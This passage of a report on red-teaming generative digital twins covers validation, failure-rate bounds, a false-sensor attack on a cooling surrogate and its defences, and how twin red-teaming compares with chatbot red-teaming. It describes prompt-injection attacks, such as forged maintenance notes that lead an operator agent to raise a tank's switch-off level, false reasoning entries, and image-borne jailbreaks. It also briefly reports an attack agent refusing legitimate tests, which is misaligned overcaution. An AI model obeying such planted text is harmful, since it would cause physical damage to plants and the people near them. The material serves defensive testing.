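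Some of the differences came from the trial itself, because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Others came from the simulator, whose car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope imprecisely. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the twin was good enough to choose track tests but not to guarantee the real car's behaviour. The trial took about eight people half a day to set up and another half-day to run, so the quicker checks come first.

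### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Testers can more easily judge whether a failure would occur in the plant if they know how well the twin matched it beforehand. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) divides the work of checking a twin into three tasks. Verification determines whether a program correctly solves the equations of its mathematical model. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Uncertainty quantification estimates the uncertainty in the model's results and how much each source contributes.

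For the tank, verification includes checking that the program takes 500 seconds to raise the water from 1 metre to 2 with the pump on and the drain open. A twin that omits the valve's delay can pass this check, because its program correctly solves an incomplete set of equations. Validation compares the twin with the real tank and would reveal the omission, but only if somebody closes the real valve. If the engineers know only that the delay is between 20 and 40 seconds, uncertainty quantification gives a range of forecasts instead of one. With the pump stuck on and the drain shut, the water would rise 10 to 20 centimetres after the order to close the valve, so it would reach or pass the rim.

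The twin must be compared with the plant repeatedly, because the plant, its sensors and the models all change. A worn pump or a replacement sensor can invalidate last year's comparison. The right measure of error depends on how the twin is used. Average error may be enough for planning maintenance, but a red team needs to know the worst errors near the limits it is testing. The National Academies found that methods for assessing fidelity are mature for some models based on physical equations, but less so for models fitted to data and for systems that combine many components. Generative twins are often both fitted to data and built from many components.

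### A worked case: the UK airspace twin

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example, a twin of the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre that is used to train and test AI agents for air traffic control. It can replay recorded traffic or follow a live feed. A generative model trained on past flights produces varied paths for each type of aircraft, and equations for the aircraft's energy keep the paths physically plausible.

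The team organised its evidence as an assurance case, which breaks a broad claim, such as "the twin is accurate", into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. One narrower claim is that the twin reproduces the variation among descending Boeing 737-800s. To test it, the team compared generated descents with real ones kept out of the training data.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the real and generated distributions of time taken to reach the bottom of the descent was 0.158, so the shares of real and generated flights that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance, the average shift in time needed to turn one distribution into the other, was 31.8 seconds. Pepper and colleagues say such distances are hard to interpret, though a regulator could set thresholds for them in future.

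They also compared the twin's single most likely forecast with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending 737-800s, its average error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, against 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet a minute for BADA, the standard aircraft performance model. The twin was clearly more accurate, but an error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would put the forecast altitude more than 1,100 feet out. Controllers in this kind of airspace normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 nautical miles horizontally.

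A different test used 31 exercises from a course for trainee controllers. Trainees had run each exercise 32 times in the training college's simulator. The team gave the twin the same starting positions and instructions and measured every six seconds how far each aircraft was from its counterpart in the simulator. Instructors suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors were well below both limits in all 31 exercises.

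Unlike the statistical distances, the instructors' limits relate the measurement to a purpose. But the twin was compared with another simulator, and for these exercises it used a separate predictor tuned to imitate that simulator, so the result doesn't validate the generative model. Averaging over aircraft, moments and runs can also hide a large error when two aircraft pass.

A red team would have to be especially careful with emergencies. Someone has to set up events such as radio failures by hand, and the published comparisons don't measure the twin's accuracy during such events. The assurance case also covers only the twin's fidelity, not how an AI agent and the twin behave together.

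### What the number of runs can show

Suppose a team draws 1,000 scenarios at random, runs them in the twin and sees no failure. If the true failure rate in the twin is p, the chance of this result is (1 - p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The highest rate that would still give such a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

The team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For large numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. The table also shows the computing time for one-hour simulations run one after another.

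| Random runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 20 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14 months |

A rate of 0.3 per cent may still be too high. If each scenario represents one filling of the tank and the pump fills it ten times a day, that rate would mean a flood about every 33 days.

The bound applies only to the distribution the team sampled scenarios from. If the tank's drain never seizes in that distribution, even a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about what happens when it does. Fremont and colleagues sampled 1,294 pedestrian scenarios and found that 2 per cent were unsafe. They had drawn the pedestrian's starting delay uniformly from 7 to 15 seconds, and a different range could have given a different percentage for the same car.

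The bound also applies only to that twin. For the plant, the team has to allow for missed failures:

$$p_{\text{plant}} \le p_{\text{twin}} + m$$

Here m is the share of scenarios that the twin passes but the plant fails. Suppose the team repeats 20 randomly chosen scenarios in the plant and finds no missed failure. The table shows that m could still be as high as 14 per cent. The upper bound on the plant's failure rate is then also about 14 per cent, and running the twin another 10,000 times would hardly lower it.

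Directed search doesn't give a failure rate, because it favours scenarios that are likely to fail. In the contest run by Khandait and colleagues, the simulated car never broke its speed limit under random sampling. If random sampling used all 15,000 permitted simulations, the failure rate for those random inputs is below 0.02 per cent. With reinforcement learning, the car broke the same limit after about 31 simulations on average.

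The search doesn't show that the car fails once in 31 drives, because it drew some scenarios more often than chance would have. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the true rate from such a sample, but only if they know how much more often the search drew each scenario. Without that information, a search that finds no failures doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate either. The team can report only which search method it used, what the attacker could change and how many simulations it ran.

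## Turning findings into design changes and retests

Once a team has confirmed a failure as far as it can, it has to decide how urgent the failure is, what caused it and what to change.

Take a cooling channel in which the hottest point of the coolant must stay below 338 kelvin. No thermometer fits there, so operators rely on a twin, whose surrogate calculates the temperature from other readings, including the coolant's speed at the inlet. The coolant enters at 300 kelvin. With a constant supply of heat, the temperature at the hottest point is

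$$T = 300 + \frac{160}{v}$$

where v is the inlet speed in metres a second. The numbers are invented, but the attack is realistic. In examples that Roy and colleagues show, attacks on two of their four surrogates raised the reported inlet speed from about 4.5 to about 4.8 metres a second.

Suppose the pump weakens and the speed falls to 4.0. The hottest point reaches 340 kelvin, 2 kelvin above the limit. An attacker replaces the speed reading with 4.75, and the twin displays 331 kelvin. The operators see a margin of 7 kelvin, so they do nothing.

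### The record and its rank

The record has to let somebody else repeat the attack and judge how much it matters.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | True inlet speed 4.0 m/s, reported speed 4.75 m/s, all other readings true |
| Access needed | Permission to write one value to the twin's data feed |
| Consequence | The display shows 331 K while the coolant is at 340 K, and no alarm sounds |
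| Reproducibility | 20 of 20 reruns, and at every tested speed below 4.2 m/s |
| Confirmed on | The original simulator, not the plant |

The team then ranks the finding by its consequence, using how easily an attacker could reach the entry point to order findings of similar severity. This is safer than the common shortcut of scoring both factors from 1 to 5 and multiplying them. Multiplying gives the same score of 5 to an overheated reactor that an attacker could cause only with a closely guarded key and to a flickering screen that any visitor could cause.

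This finding ranks high on both counts, because a single false value hides overheating. An attack that alters ten heat readings might change the prediction more, but it would rank lower if a simple check on the profile's shape already caught it. Roy and colleagues recommend protecting the inlet speed and temperature readings, because most of their successful single-input attacks used one of the two.

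### From cause to remedy

To find the cause, the team runs the original simulator with the false speed, 4.75 metres a second. The simulator returns 333.7 kelvin, which is correct for that speed. The false reading therefore accounts for 6.3 kelvin of the twin's 9-kelvin error, and the surrogate accounts for the other 2.7. Retraining the surrogate can remove only the 2.7 kelvin, so the display would still show about 334 kelvin and the alarm would not sound.

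| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate had little training data near the failure | More simulations there | Simulator time and a new validation |
| The surrogate overreacts to readings that hardly matter | A different architecture | Training and validating a new model |
| One false reading can mislead the twin | A redundant sensor | Hardware, calibration and perhaps a shutdown to fit it |
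| Nobody notices readings that contradict each other | A mass or energy balance check | False alarms, and other readings that the attacker can't alter |
| An agent can issue a harmful command | Limits on its commands | Some useful actions blocked |
| The plant has no safe response when a check fails | A fallback controller | A second controller to build and maintain |
| Some error remains that nobody can remove | A narrower operating range | Lost output |

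### Checking the reading

A second flow meter would expose the false speed if it had its own cable and account. With only two meters, the operators would know that one was wrong but not which one, so plants that need an automatic answer install three and use the middle value. Access to untampered meters probably helped the agents in Qianxue Xia's solar-power study in a similar way.

An energy balance check needs no second flow meter. It compares the heat that the coolant appears to carry away with the heat that enters the channel:

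$$r = \frac{\left|\rho A c\, v\,(T_{out} - T_{in}) - P\right|}{P}$$

Here ρ is the coolant's density, A is the cross-section of the channel, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of coolant by one kelvin, and P is the heating power. T_in and T_out are the coolant's measured inlet and outlet temperatures. Raising the reported speed from 4.0 to 4.75 makes the apparent heat removal 19 per cent too high. If ordinary sensor errors stay below 5 per cent, an alarm set at 5 per cent detects the attack. The formula assumes steady conditions. While the plant heats up or cools down, its metal also stores or releases heat, so the check needs a wider tolerance or an extra term for that heat.

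The tests of *BALLAST*, the network defence that uses a twin as its safety check, include a similar monitor for water. It compares the change in a tank's volume with the flow through its valve and pump. If the twin's output matches the sensor readings but the change in volume doesn't match the flow, the monitor reports manipulated readings. If the twin's output suddenly differs from the sensor readings while the change in volume does match the flow, it reports a faulty twin.

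The test attack corrupted 10 per cent of the records used to retrain the twin, and counted as successful if the twin then approved an action that took the plant outside its safe range. The monitor cut the success rate from 78.5 to 12.1 per cent. The paper reports 100 trials, which would give whole percentages if each trial counted once, so it's unclear exactly what these rates measure. The monitor can't detect an attacker who changes the sensor readings and the command records together so that the water still balances. The energy check has the same weakness if the attacker can also alter the outlet thermometer.

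### Repairing the surrogate

Roy and colleagues propose ensembles, physics-based checks, sensitivity regularisation and formal verification, but test none of them. The follow-up study, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, tested two other defences on Burgers' equation. One is targeted retraining (termed "active learning" in the study), which starts with 50 simulations and repeatedly attacks the surrogate with differential evolution. After each round, it adds 20 simulations, some at the weak points, and retrains the surrogate. If the error on clean inputs rises by more than 10 per cent, the next round includes a larger share of ordinary cases.

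The other defence is a denoising layer. It compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers and expands them again, which tends to remove deviations from the usual pattern. The layer then uses a learned weight to mix the result with the original input.

Every strategy had the same budget of 600 simulations. The table gives the average relative errors. For attacked inputs, the study compares the surrogate's prediction with the solver's output for the same altered input.

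| Training strategy | Error on clean inputs | Error on attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60 per cent randomly altered inputs | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Denoising layer | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Targeted retraining | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Targeted retraining and denoising | 1.21% | 0.83% |

Random alterations produced much of the gain in robustness without any search for weak points, but slightly reduced clean accuracy. Targeted retraining improved both robustness and clean accuracy. The final attacks were searched for anew against the retrained surrogates, but they used the same kind of disturbance as the training, a smooth bump across about 20 neighbouring points. The table therefore doesn't show how the defences would handle a single false value or a slow drift. The study calls its results preliminary, and Burgers' equation is much simpler than the equations for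 flow through a reactor.

Computing time could also be an obstacle, since 600 heat-exchanger simulations at 45 to 90 minutes each would take 19 to 38 days on one machine. A denoising layer would not help with the false inlet speed, because 4.75 metres a second is an ordinary value and there are no neighbouring readings to check it against.

The original attacks give some support for changing the architecture, since two surrogates with nearly the same clean error failed at very different rates. An ensemble is less promising for this finding. Even though attacks had low transfer rates between designs, accurate surrogates of any design would all calculate about 334 kelvin from the false speed, and their agreement would only make the display more convincing.

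Sensitivity regularisation might even do harm. Roy and colleagues suggest training a surrogate to spread its sensitivity over more inputs while reducing the total. But a surrogate that responded less to the inlet speed would be less accurate, and spreading the sensitivity to readings with no physical effect would give an attacker more inputs to exploit. It would be better to train the surrogate to match the simulator's own sensitivity to each input.

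### Proving limits on the output

Researchers have now tested formal verification on neural operators. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) calculate limits that a prediction can't cross for any input in a stated set. The method starts with upper and lower bounds on the input and carries them through the model layer by layer. The final bounds hold even for inputs in that set that nobody has tried.

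Earlier verifiers covered only the points at which a program samples the input, so they can miss changes between those points. In one counterexample, the input has eight sample points, and a disturbance is zero at each of them but reaches 0.2 in between. A check on the eight points finds no change, although the operator's true output shifts by 0.1 everywhere. Hsiang and colleagues avoid this error by bounding the whole curve, using a limit on how steep it can be between points.

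The method can also bound a prediction's error without knowing the right answer. It calculates how badly the prediction violates the physical equation and converts this into a maximum error. For Poisson's equation, which describes steady heat in a rod among other things, the bound is

$$\text{error} \le \frac{L^2}{8}\,\varepsilon_r + \delta_b$$

where L is the length of the rod, ε_r is the largest violation of the equation and δ_b is the largest error at the ends. For a rod of length 1 with a violation of at most 0.08 and an end error of at most 0.001, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.011.

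Hsiang and colleagues applied the method to several textbook equations and to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, and report that each calculation took no more than a few hours on one graphics processor. But running time grows quickly with detail. In two dimensions, doubling the number of points along each side makes the tighter of their two methods about 16 times slower.

The certified guarantees are narrow. The bounds for a whole set of inputs limit how far the prediction can move, but not how far it is from the truth. The error bound measures distance from the truth for only one input at a time. It also requires a formula like the one above for the plant's own equations, and somebody would have to derive that formula for the coolant. Even a certified surrogate could still return 333.7 kelvin for a false speed of 4.75.

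### Retraining agents on difficult scenarios

Teams can also use red-team scenarios to retrain the software that acts on a twin's data. *EdgeAgentX-DT* (July 2025) does this for software agents that route messages in a military network. In each round, the agents first work in the network and pool what they learn in a shared policy. The system then updates the twin to match the network and trains the policy there on generated scenarios. When the policy does badly on a scenario, the generator produces variations of it. The agents then receive the improved policy.

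The evaluation simulated 20 mobile nodes in a 5-by-5-kilometre area. During jamming, the retrained agents lost about 15 per cent of their throughput (the data delivered each second), compared with 30 per cent for an earlier version without the twin. Their delays rose by 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the earlier version. Their training levelled off after 100 to 120 episodes instead of about 150.

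A version with the twin but no generated scenarios needed 130 to 140 episodes and improved throughput over the earlier version by about 10 per cent. The full system improved it by about 20 to 25 per cent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. This comparison separates the effect of the scenarios from that of extra practice in a twin. For combined jamming and node failure, though, the paper says only that the version without generated scenarios "struggled more".

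The numbers may be unreliable. A caption elsewhere in the paper lists throughput losses of a few per cent and 10 to 15 per cent for what is described as the same jamming scenario, and one learning curve is described in the text as "hypothetical". The "real" network was also a simulation, so the experiment didn't test whether the training would carry over to radios in the field.

Such retraining can also teach agents to exploit the twin's errors. If the simulated jammer never changes channel, an agent that switches channel once will appear to have solved the problem. The team should therefore train on only some of the scenarios it finds, and include scenarios written by a person or another generator in the retest.

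### Vetting an action before it reaches the plant

Retraining makes bad actions less likely but doesn't block them. BALLAST, published in October 2026, puts a twin between a security program and a water-treatment plant to block the program's bad actions. The program regularly changes the network addresses of the plant's controllers so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. Each change can delay or lose control messages, and a message lost at the wrong moment can leave a valve in the wrong position.

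Before each address change, the twin forecasts the plant's condition over the next ten seconds. A fixed rule, which the paper calls a shield, rejects the change if the forecast comes too close to a limit. For one tank, the permitted level is 500 to 800 millimetres. The shield narrows this range at each end by a guard band of 30 millimetres and about 11 more for the twin's forecast error, so the forecast must stay between roughly 541 and 759. Otherwise, the old addresses stay in use.

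The study tested this in 50 half-hour runs with an emulated network and a simulated plant. The table compares it with no address changes, with changes every 60 seconds, and with a learned scheduler that has no twin. A violation means the water's acidity (pH) was outside its permitted range for two consecutive one-second readings.

| Defence | Violations in 50 runs | Control messages lost | Intruder's probes that reached a live address |
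|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 99.5% |
| Change every 60 seconds | 16 | 12.30% | 35.2% |
| Learned scheduler | 5 | 5.90% | 12.4% |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.08% | 14.8% |

The twin-based defence stopped slightly fewer probes than the learned scheduler because the shield rejected about one change in ten. The defence had no violations in 50 runs, but the true rate per run could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. The scheduler had five violations, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.056). When the researchers removed the shield, violations rose to eight.

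That doesn't prove the twin's forecast is necessary. The plant's tanks respond over minutes, while an address change disturbs the network for a fraction of a second, so a much simpler rule that allowed changes only when the plant was already well within its limits might work equally well. The paper acknowledges that nobody has run this comparison. It also used no industrial hardware, and published measurements suggest that its method of changing addresses would severely slow some commercial network switches.

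The same arrangement suits an operator agent. Software outside the language model can hold the tank's switch-off level between 1.5 and 2.1 metres, whatever the agent requests. In Vyas and Mercangöz's chemical-plant tests, fixed rules outside the model also reduced the number of stops. However, the rule will sometimes reject the right action, such as setting a higher level before a fire drill.

A rejected command also needs a safe alternative. Keeping the old network addresses is harmless, but keeping the last command could flood the tank if that command was "pump on". Varlamis and colleagues point to the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, trusted one that takes over when the plant leaves a certified range. The range has to leave the trusted controller enough time to act. If it needs 20 seconds to stop the pump and the water rises 5 millimetres a second,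 it must take over while the water is still at least 10 centimetres below the rim.

### Retesting with old and new attacks

Repeating the original attack shows whether the change fixed the reported failure. In the cooling channel, the false speed of 4.75 now produces a 19 per cent mismatch in the energy balance, and the alarm sounds. The team keeps this attack as a regression test and repeats it after every later change to check that the fault hasn't returned.

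An attacker who knows about the new check won't use 4.75. Suppose the true speed is 4.1, which puts the hottest point at 339 kelvin. The attacker reports 4.3, which is less than 5 per cent too high and so doesn't trigger the balance check. Even a perfect surrogate then displays 337.2 kelvin, and the operators again see a safe state. The testers should therefore know how each fix works and search for a way around it. In the simulated control room, attacks that adapted to each model succeeded far more often than recorded ones.

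No software change will remove this remaining error, because the check is limited by the accuracy of the sensors. The owner can narrow the operating range instead. At the true limit of 338 kelvin, the coolant has warmed by 38 kelvin. A speed reading that is 5 per cent too high reduces the displayed rise to 38/1.05, or 36.2 kelvin, so the display shows 336.2 kelvin. Setting the alarm at a displayed 335 kelvin covers this error and leaves 1.2 kelvin for the surrogate's error. The coolant then carries about 8 per cent less heat at the same flow, because the permitted rise falls from 38 to 35 kelvin.

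Failures that occur only sometimes need more reruns. If a language-model agent obeys a forged note one time in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten reruns will all pass even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes 29 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

A guardrail also needs a new test when the model behind it changes. With the same guardrails and safety adviser, one control-room model lost safety functions far more often than another. In the water-treatment study, the shield stayed the same while the twin was replaced. There were no violations with the standard twin, one with a smaller twin and two with a twin trained without the water-balance rule. These counts are too small to rank the twins. Retesting is still needed because the shield's margin depends on the forecast error of a particular twin, and a retrained twin may make larger errors in different places.

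Equipment changes also affect the results. When the researchers gave the twin outdated pump and valve settings to simulate wear, violations rose from none to five in 50 runs, and the share of an intruder's probes that the system detected fell from 94 to 78 per cent. The owner should therefore schedule retests after maintenance and at regular intervals, as well as after software updates.

### The release decision and the safety case

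Suppose that, after retraining, the surrogate's largest error in a new round of attacks is 0.8 kelvin. That is within the 1.2 kelvin allowed, so the manager can approve the twin with conditions. The twin may advise operators but not control the pump, the alarm threshold stays at 335 kelvin, and the balance check must be running. If the check fails, the display goes blank and the operators use a conventional procedure with a larger margin. If the error had been 2 kelvin, the manager could have lowered the alarm threshold again, paid for more training or postponed the release.

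Release can also happen in stages. The plan for the water-treatment defence begins with 14 days in which the system observes but changes nothing. The system then runs for another 14 days with twice the guard band and at least 240 seconds between changes, and has to complete 5,000 changes without a violation. At that spacing, 14 days allow only 5,040 changes, so the system would have to make almost every change as soon as it was permitted, and in practice the stage would need to last longer.

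A safety case ties this evidence to the claims it supports. For the cooling twin, the main claim could be that an attacker who alters one reading can't hide a temperature above 338 kelvin. Three narrower claims support it:

- The balance check detects any speed reading that is more than 5 per cent too high.
- The lower alarm setting covers smaller errors in the speed.
- The surrogate's own error stays below 1.2 kelvin.

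Each claim needs evidence, such as the retest logs, and a list of assumptions. One assumption here is that the attacker can't also alter the outlet thermometer. If a contractor later connects that thermometer to the flow meter's network, the claim loses its support and the team has to reopen the case. The scenario records in Varlamis and colleagues' framework make such dependencies easier to trace.

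The case should also record the original failure, the attacks the team tried, and the ones it left out. "No failures found" would poorly support the claim about the surrogate if the testers had searched for only an hour or had never varied the inlet temperature. In this example, the retest altered only the speed, but the main claim covers any single reading. The team must either attack the other readings or restrict the claim to speed.

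### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate digital twins as such, but it classes AI systems as high-risk for certain uses, including as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That probably covers a twin whose alarm protects a power station's cooling, but not one that only plans factory output. The Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a system like BALLAST might fall outside the category even though a mistake in it could disturb the plant.

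The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life and to test it against preset measures and thresholds before it goes on the market or into service. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against corrupted training data and against inputs designed to make the model fail, which would include the false inlet speed. The Act doesn't prescribe red-teaming for these systems, but a provider would find it hard to show that a system resists such inputs without trying some.

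These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as pressure equipment. A system already in use by the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, so an owner who plans to retrain a twin regularly should describe those changes in the original assessment.

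## How the practice differs from red-teaming chatbots

Most published work on red-teaming AI concerns chatbots and general-purpose software agents. Testers usually look for text the model should not have written or actions it should not have taken on someone's computer. A generative twin with an operator agent has the same weaknesses, and it is also connected to a plant that can overheat or flood.

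### How testers attack chatbots and agents

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes expert, public and automated red-teaming. Experts know about security or a subject such as medicine. Members of the public need no such training and may find failures that experts wouldn't look for, such as a chatbot that misunderstands a regional dialect. Automated attackers can try far more prompts than people can.

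Developers combine these methods. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on OpenAI's GPT-5. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* lists the decisions behind such work, including who joins the team and how much access they get. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs a public arena with more than 23,000 red-teamers, who compete to get models to break their safety rules.

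*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that automated red-teaming usually needs two models besides the target, one to write the attacks and one to judge the target's replies. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent that turned one person's plain-language goals into 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attack success rate was 85 per cent, but the target was a mid-size model from April 2025. One of the agent's developers said the agent sometimes refused to help with legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the goals as harmful.

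OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. Each training scenario had its own threat model; for example, the attacker might control only the body of an email. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of new scenarios against GPT-5.1, and human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts that GPT-Red and the testers each had.

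One of GPT-Red's attacks inserts a false entry into the notes a model makes while reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) quotes a researcher who compares the attack to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked. For the tank, the false entry might be that the operator agent has already compared the sensor with a second gauge. According to OpenAI, such attacks succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red.

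Resistance to one attacker doesn't guarantee resistance to others. Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0 per cent of cases, barely below its predecessor's 20.8 per cent, according to figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests use different kinds of injection, so the results don't conflict, but an owner who retrains an operator agent against one attacker should test it with another.

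On the same benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on it in 129 browser scenarios. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model. The rate for repeated attempts is more relevant to a plant's owner, because someone who can file a maintenance note every day gets 15 attempts in about two weeks.

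### Following an agent's steps

Some newer tests examine the steps an agent takes on the way to a failure. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) hid instructions in the documents and messages that simulated office agents read. Their attacker measured how far each agent got through a malicious task and used this to improve the next attempt, much as a robustness value guides a search towards a flood. In a simulated Slack workspace, it succeeded in 77.1 per cent of cases, compared with 58.3 per cent for the best earlier automatic method. They then used the recorded steps to build a monitor that interrupts similar sequences, which cut the attack's success rate to near zero without stopping ordinary work.

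They also warn that a weak agent can look safe because it can't complete the malicious task. A small operator agent that is too unreliable to change the switch-off level would do well in such a test but might do worse after an upgrade.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for the routes by which a hidden instruction reaches an agent. The program gives the agent ordinary requests, such as checking unread emails, and records which source and tool bring in the instruction. It then temporarily blocks that route and searches for others. For the tank's operator agent, such a search might show that a planted sentence gets in through the tool that searches maintenance notes but not through the one that summarises them.

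### Microsoft's programme

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-documented programmes, Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft founded the team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. For each attack, the team describes the system, the person it is imitating, the method, the weakness and the impact. That person may mean no harm. In a plant, it could be a tired operator who types the level in centimetres instead of metres.

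The team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it, as the plan for the tank did. It favours simple attacks because real attackers do. One image model usually refused text requests for illegal content but often complied when the team wrote the requests on a picture. For the same reason, a red team testing a digital twin should try a forged maintenance note before calculating the most damaging change to a surrogate's inputs.

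Several small weaknesses can add up to a serious one. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. A planted instruction then made the application write a script that called those functions, and running the script exposed private data.

Another operation found a flaw outside the AI model. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, so a malicious file could make the service send requests to internal systems. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A twin also depends on ordinary software, so testers who examine only its learned models could miss a flaw like this.

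Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but less well in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where their team asks experts. They don't mention process engineering, but it probably belongs with the specialised fields.

Microsoft's red team finds the faults and the product teams fix them, sometimes over several rounds of attack and repair. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This standard is harder to apply to a power station, because someone who wants to cause a blackout may not care about profit. Microsoft's account of its own work also omits how often the products failed.

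### The two practices compared

| Question | Chatbot or general-purpose agent | Generative twin |
|---|---|---|
| What do testers attack? | The model, and increasingly the application around it | Surrogates, generated code and operator agents, with their data links and controllers |
| What can the attacker change? | Prompts, documents, web pages and the output of tools | The same kinds of text, plus sensor readings, commands and equipment settings |
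| Who judges failure? | A person or model applying a written policy, or a program that checks what an agent changed | Usually a program that compares the simulated plant with a limit |
| How repeatable is a run? | Replies often vary | Exactly repeatable with a fixed seed, unless a language model takes part |
| Which skills does the team need? | Security, languages, cultural knowledge and subject expertise | Process and control engineering, machine learning, security and experience of operating the plant |
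| What sets the severity? | The policy and where people use the model | Physical damage, injury and lost service |
| How do developers repair a fault? | More training, filters and limits on tools | The same methods, plus extra sensors, physical safety devices and a narrower operating range |
| Who needs to know? | The developer, then others whose models may share the flaw | The plant's operators first, then its suppliers and the model's developer |

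Some false readings, such as a sudden jump in a tank's level, are detectable because they violate physical limits. Text has no comparable limits, because anyone can type any sentence. An operator agent uses both readings and text, so an attacker might add a note that explains away an impossible reading.

Randomness makes it harder to interpret a single result from a language model. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and counted the genders in the pictures. A conventional tank simulation with fixed inputs needs only one run, but if it includes an operator agent, its results can vary between runs, so it needs repeated runs too.

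The severity of a chatbot's failure depends heavily on what people use it for. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that both helps with creative writing and summarises patients' records. A mistake in a patient's summary is much more serious than one in a story. In a plant, engineers can often calculate the damage from a failure, but they still have to decide whether a flooded floor is worse than an empty sprinkler tank.

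The biggest difference in repair is that a plant can have protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as the tank's float switch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that many known weaknesses of AI models have no complete fix, and recommends designs that stay secure when the model fails. A chatbot has no real equivalent, since reading the answer may be enough to cause the harm. A filter can check the answer first, but it has to evaluate the text to do so.

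Red-teamers also have to tell the right people about a flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe an attack that extracted training data from a language model. Researchers told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Two factories could likewise share a weakness if their operator agents use the same language model. The researchers who attacked Llama Scout published harmful outputs without first coordinating with Meta. Publishing findings about a plant in the same way could give an attacker usable instructions long before the next maintenance shutdown.

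### Judging an answer and judging a water level

A tester might ask a chatbot how to stop a tank's float switch from cutting off the pump. A plumber may need this information to replace the switch, and a saboteur could use it to cause a flood. If the chatbot explains how, two careful people could disagree about whether it failed the test, because that depends on the developer's policy, how detailed the answer is and who they think is asking.

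In the twin, the tester instead sends the operator agent a forged note. The agent raises the switch-off level, and the simulated water reaches 3.02 metres. This exceeds the 3-metre limit, so the run is a failure, which a program can detect by comparing the two numbers.

Test sets for chatbots often leave the meaning of harm unclear. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that one dataset, BeaverTails, defines harm by successful attacks and unsafe output, which doesn't specify what makes an output unsafe. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined another set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of the set's ten prompts about political activity a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

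An inaccurate judge can make one model look safer than another when both are equally vulnerable. If a share α of attacks truly succeed, the judge will on average report

$$m = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

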